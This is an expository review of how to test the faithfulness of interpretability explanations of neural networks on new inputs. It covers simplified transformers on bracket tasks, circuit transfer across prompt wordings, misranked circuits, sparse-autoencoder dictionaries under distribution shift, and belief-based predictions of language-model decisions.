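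In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it, rather than minimizing the total description length. They do this because the evaluator has the complete network. A point that doesn't fit the curve for ice-cream sales may be noise that a good curve should ignore, but an explanation that disagrees with the network is wrong about what the network does.

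A minimum level also removes an arbitrary choice, as three made-up explanations of a bird classifier show:

| Length in bits | Agreement with the network | Total, 1,000 pictures | Total, 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 569 | 47,000 |
| 400 | 97% | 594 | 19,800 |
| 3,000 | 99.5% | 3,045 | 7,500 |

Choosing by total length selects the shortest explanation with 1,000 pictures and the longest with 100,000. The evaluator can run the network on any number of pictures, so that number doesn't indicate how much detail they need. If they instead require 95% agreement, they choose the 400-bit explanation in both cases.

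Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to reconstruct each component it covers to within a set tolerance, because an explanation can match the network's final answers and still be wrong about how the network reaches them. They acknowledge that complexity depends on the reader, and measure it on the network's decomposition into parts to avoid asking people. The evaluator still has to choose the inputs on which to measure faithfulness. On ordinary Waterbirds pictures, the explanation "it goes by the bird" correctly predicts 95% of the answers of a network that uses only the background, so it would pass a test that compared only answers and required 90% agreement.

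## Testing an explanation on new inputs

If backgrounds match birds only half the time, the explanation "it goes by the bird" predicts about half the answers of a network that follows the background, instead of 95%. Faithfulness, or how closely an explanation reproduces a model's behavior, therefore depends on the inputs, as accuracy does. A network may also handle new inputs well while a simplified version of it fails on them, or the other way round.

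### Simplified networks and unfamiliar brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) compared small transformers with simplified versions of the same models. They trained the transformers on sequences of 20 types of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket and pairs can be nested up to ten deep. They tested how well the models predicted closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. This requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

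The trained transformers seemed to work in two steps. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the open bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second step. Each position has a *query* and a *key*, both lists of numbers, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. One simplification kept only the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in keys and queries across 1,000 training sequences. Another sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each key or query with the centre of its cluster. A third put all of a position's attention on its single best match.

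With only four directions, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose brackets were arranged in familiar ways. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Versions simplified by clustering had the same problem. An evaluator who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated how well the network handles unfamiliar arrangements.

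Putting all the attention on the best match led to the opposite mistake. This simplified version matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements and diverged only when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. The original got about 75% of those deeper cases right. The simplified version did slightly better because it removed the attention that the original gave to other brackets even when it attended most to the correct one. An explanation that passes one out-of-distribution test can therefore fail another.

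The researchers found a similar drop in faithfulness in larger transformers that predicted the next character of code. They trained these models on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. Each layer has several heads, which attend separately. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps to predict the next bracket.

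The drop was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. That head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. A complete explanation would simplify many heads at once, and Friedman and colleagues think this might make the differences larger.

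### Small signals that matter

Keeping only a few directions is a complexity penalty on the explanation, and it can remove something the network depends on. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new data.

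The researchers then kept only a network's top principal components, the directions in which its internal state varies most. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance with fewer than four. When they removed the top components instead, the network retained more accuracy on the hard feature than on the easy one.

Suppose the easy feature moves the internal state 10 units either way along one line, and the hard feature moves it 1 unit either way along another. The variances are 100 and 1, so an explanation that keeps only the largest component keeps 99% of the variance but loses the hard feature completely. The network can still use the hard feature, because a later layer can multiply the small signal by a large weight. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that their networks used both signals. Pushing the state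 along each feature's direction changed the network's answer about that feature, and the hard feature needed a much smaller push.

If new inputs depend more on hard features than the old ones did, a simplification that keeps only the largest signals will fail on them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the results on brackets, though their own networks and tasks were different. They expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because these are trained to minimize the squared error in reconstructing the internal state, and large signals contribute most to that error. The share of variance an explanation keeps is therefore a poor measure of its faithfulness. Running the simplified network and comparing its answers with the original's is a better test.

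### Circuits on other wordings

Researchers often use prompts with a single wording to look for a language model's circuit for a task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether such circuits also account for the model's behaviour on other versions of the same task. Each circuit consisted of the 5% of the model's connections that seemed to matter most.

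To score a circuit, they replaced the signals on all the other connections with signals from a prompt that has a different answer. They then measured the margin by which the model favoured the correct answer over the wrong ones. The score is

(circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) / (full model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

where the empty circuit has all its signals replaced. If the margins are 4 for the circuit, 1 for the empty circuit and 5 for the full model, the score is 3/4. A score of 1 matches the full model. Scores above 1 mean that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, and negative scores mean that it does worse than the empty circuit.

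In one task, the prompt lists eight objects in eight labelled boxes and asks what is in one of them. The researchers found a separate circuit for each position of that box in the list. These are some of the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model:

| Circuit found on questions about | Tested on the first box | Tested on the fourth box | Tested on the eighth box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first box | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
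| The fourth box | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| The eighth box | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The first-box circuit works almost as well on the fourth box as on the first, but it mostly fails on the eighth. Someone who tested it only on the first few boxes might have called it the model's circuit for looking things up in a list. Other circuits transferred well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, a circuit found on sums written in digits scored 0.93 on those sums and 1.00 on sums written in words.

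The researchers compared 136 pairs of prompt versions across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each version also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the one found on the target version by more than chance variation between test prompts would explain. This rule can be too harsh. On questions about the third box, for example, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.96 and the third-box circuit scored 1.08, so the transfer counted as a failure even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1.

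A circuit can also do well on varied inputs by combining several mechanisms. In Llama, the circuit for sums scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on sums. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections were in at least one of the two separate circuits, with 15% only in the circuit for sums and 55% only in the circuit for boxes. Good scores on both tasks are therefore not evidence that the model solves them in the same way.

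Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping largely separated the two versions without labels showing which version each prompt belonged to. In the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

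### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

An evaluator choosing between two circuits of equal size will usually prefer the one with the higher faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often that circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less well than the other. They took published language-model circuits for four tasks and made variants by replacing some components with others.

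Their faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts from the same task. For the task of completing a range of years, they instead measured how often the circuit gave a valid answer. They called a pair of circuits *misranked* if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

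The result depended on what replaced the signals outside the circuit when they computed the faithfulness score. They used signals from other prompts, average signals, or zeros. The test on fresh prompts always used signals from other prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs misranked, followed by the average loss on the fresh prompts in those pairs, in percentage points:

| Task | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
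|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1%, 2.8 points | 24.7%, 6.3 points | 19.5%, 15.0 points |
| Completing a range of years | 4.4%, 1.2 points | 6.2%, 1.1 points | 53.4%, 25.5 points |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6%, 1.5 points | 12.7%, 3.6 points | 18.6%, 5.5 points |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8%, 4.0 points | 20.2%, 15.7 points | 33.8%, 25.5 points |

When the replacement signals came from other prompts, most losses were small. The median loss was one percentage point, and about 12% of the misranked pairs lost five points or more. The researchers ran each fresh prompt with three different replacements, for a total of 300 runs, so a one-point loss can come from three runs. For circuits found by four automated methods, the score misranked between 13% and 24% of pairs, with average losses of about one to two points.

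The losses with zeros are much larger, partly because a score computed with zeros has to predict how a circuit behaves with signals from other prompts. Both conditions are artificial, since the model in normal use has neither replacement. The experiment shows that the ranking can depend heavily on the replacement, but it doesn't show that signals from other prompts are the right choice.

Geng and colleagues think misranking happens because replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit may then score well because it works well with the replacements. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts when restored. This supports their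 explanation, although they tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so a typical restoration would succeed less often.

The fresh prompts came from the same source as the others, so misranking can occur without any distribution shift. An evaluator should compare the circuits' faithfulness scores and also compare their answers with the model's.

### Feature dictionaries after a shift

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary gives each feature a direction in the network's internal state. The autoencoder's encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the state. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace a loss of faithfulness on new data to a change in the directions the network uses most.

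Suppose an internal state has two dimensions and the explanation can keep only one direction. On the new data, the average squared size of the state is 9 along its main direction and 1 at right angles to it, for a total of 10. The best explanation keeps the main direction and loses 1. An explanation fitted to old data, whose direction is now 30 degrees off the main one, loses 9 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 3.

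For explanations that keep more directions, Lim and colleagues prove that

½ γ Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ ½ (λ₁ − λ_d) Δ²

Δ measures the distance between the space the dictionary covers and the space the network mainly uses on the new data. λ₁ and λ_d are the average squared sizes along the strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the drop in average squared size from the last direction kept to the first one left out. In the example, Δ² is 0.5 and both limits equal the extra loss of 2.

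The correction needs about 2,000 unlabelled internal states from the new data. It first rotates the dictionary to cover the strongest directions in those states, while changing the features as little as possible. It then uses regression to adjust each of the dictionary's directions so that it rebuilds the new states more accurately. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features with the same strengths.

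One test gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, prompts designed to induce false answers. The researchers used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They measured how much the model's support for its prediction fell when they removed the 32 most important features. A larger fall suggests that the explanation includes features that affect the prediction. The correction raised this score from 0.74 to 0.96. Using the rebuilt state changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047 without the correction and by 0.001 with it. The gains were much smaller for a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, where the score rose from 0.789 to 0.794.

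Misalignment cannot be the whole explanation, because the rotation alone reduced Δ to zero but lowered the GPT-2 score from 0.74 to 0.44. The regression alone raised the score to 0.85. The theorem concerns reconstructing the internal state, but a dictionary can cover the right space while its individual features have the wrong effects.

The correction also makes some earlier checks out of date. A feature labelled "legal terms" will still be active on the same inputs, but its direction has changed, so its effect on the model's answers may have changed too. Since the evaluator has now fitted the explanation to the new data, testing it requires inputs that were not used in the correction.

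### Predicting actions from beliefs

An explanation can also describe a model's behaviour without referring to its internal workings. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief in a claim, can predict its answers to many different questions.

The researchers asked the model to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, judge whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, they asked for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They inferred the model's belief from some of these answers and used it to predict the others.

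With a flexible enough rule for turning beliefs into answers, one number could encode any pattern of behaviour, much as an unrestricted map can make a network match almost any algorithm. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the chance of acting to rise steadily with the belief. To predict decisions in new settings, they used

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

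where the threshold is the probability above which the instructions call for action. The constants α and β are the same for every way of wording the decision.

Suppose α is 0, β is 4 and the model's belief is 30%. If the instructions set a threshold of one third, the formula gives a 35% chance that the model acts. With a threshold of 20%, the chance is 90%. Instructions can also express the same thresholds as bets or as penalties for mistakes. For example, if a bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one otherwise, someone maximizing expected winnings would take it when their belief is above one third.

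The researchers fitted the formula to two of these framings and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three kinds of case, and then changed the framing and the kind of case together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly in all these tests and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, some of which required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet.

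More complicated versions, with a second hidden number or more flexible curves, did not predict noticeably better. The simple explanation works in new settings, but to predict what a model will do about a new patient, the observer first needs some of its other answers about that patient. The tests also involved only a single unknown with two possible values.

Beliefs can also differ between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief inferred from one run may therefore be a poor guide to the model's belief in another.

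### Matching the claim to the test

To test an explanation, the evaluator should first state which inputs it is supposed to cover and what it claims about them. "These connections reproduce the model's answers about the first box" is a much narrower claim than "this is how the model looks things up". The evaluator should also say whether the explanation only predicts the model's answers, or whether changing the parts it names changes those answers.

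Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models with the evidence for each claim. For example, a probe can show that information is readable from a network's state, but saying "the model encodes" it suggests that the model uses it. Changing a circuit can show that it affects the answer, but calling it "the circuit" suggests that there is no other. They judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence.

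A language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, produced the main ratings. When the researchers ran the same model again through an automated procedure, the figure was 41.9%. Seven language models rated all the claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 on the strength of the evidence and 0.56 on the strength of the wording. The ratings of wording therefore missed the standard of 0.6 that the researchers had set beforehand. All seven models agreed on whether a claim went beyond its evidence in only 48% of cases, so the audit gives a rough idea of how often claims are worded more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the rate as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

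After stating the claim, the evaluator should build rival explanations of the same size, so that none has an advantage from being more complicated. For example, the first-box and eighth-box circuits for the box task each contain 5% of Qwen's connections, and neither was built from questions about the six boxes in between. On those questions, the first-box circuit averages 0.76, with scores from 0.68 to 0.89. The eighth-box circuit averages 0.95, with scores from 0.86 to 1.06, so it is the better explanation over this range. A fuller test would include a random circuit of the same size and questions on which the candidates give different answers.

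Once the evaluator uses those six scores to choose a circuit, they become validation data, so the final test needs another variant. Rai and colleagues also tested the circuits on lists of two boxes, where the first-box circuit scored 0.94 and the eighth-box circuit 1.45, which reverses the ranking. Qwen answers only 68% of these shorter questions correctly, so the full model's margin may be small, which would make the scores less stable. The evaluator can still claim that the eighth-box circuit accounts for questions about the second to eighth boxes in a list of eight, where it scores between 0.86 and 1.06. The claim should exclude the first box, where the circuit scores 1.22, and lists of two.
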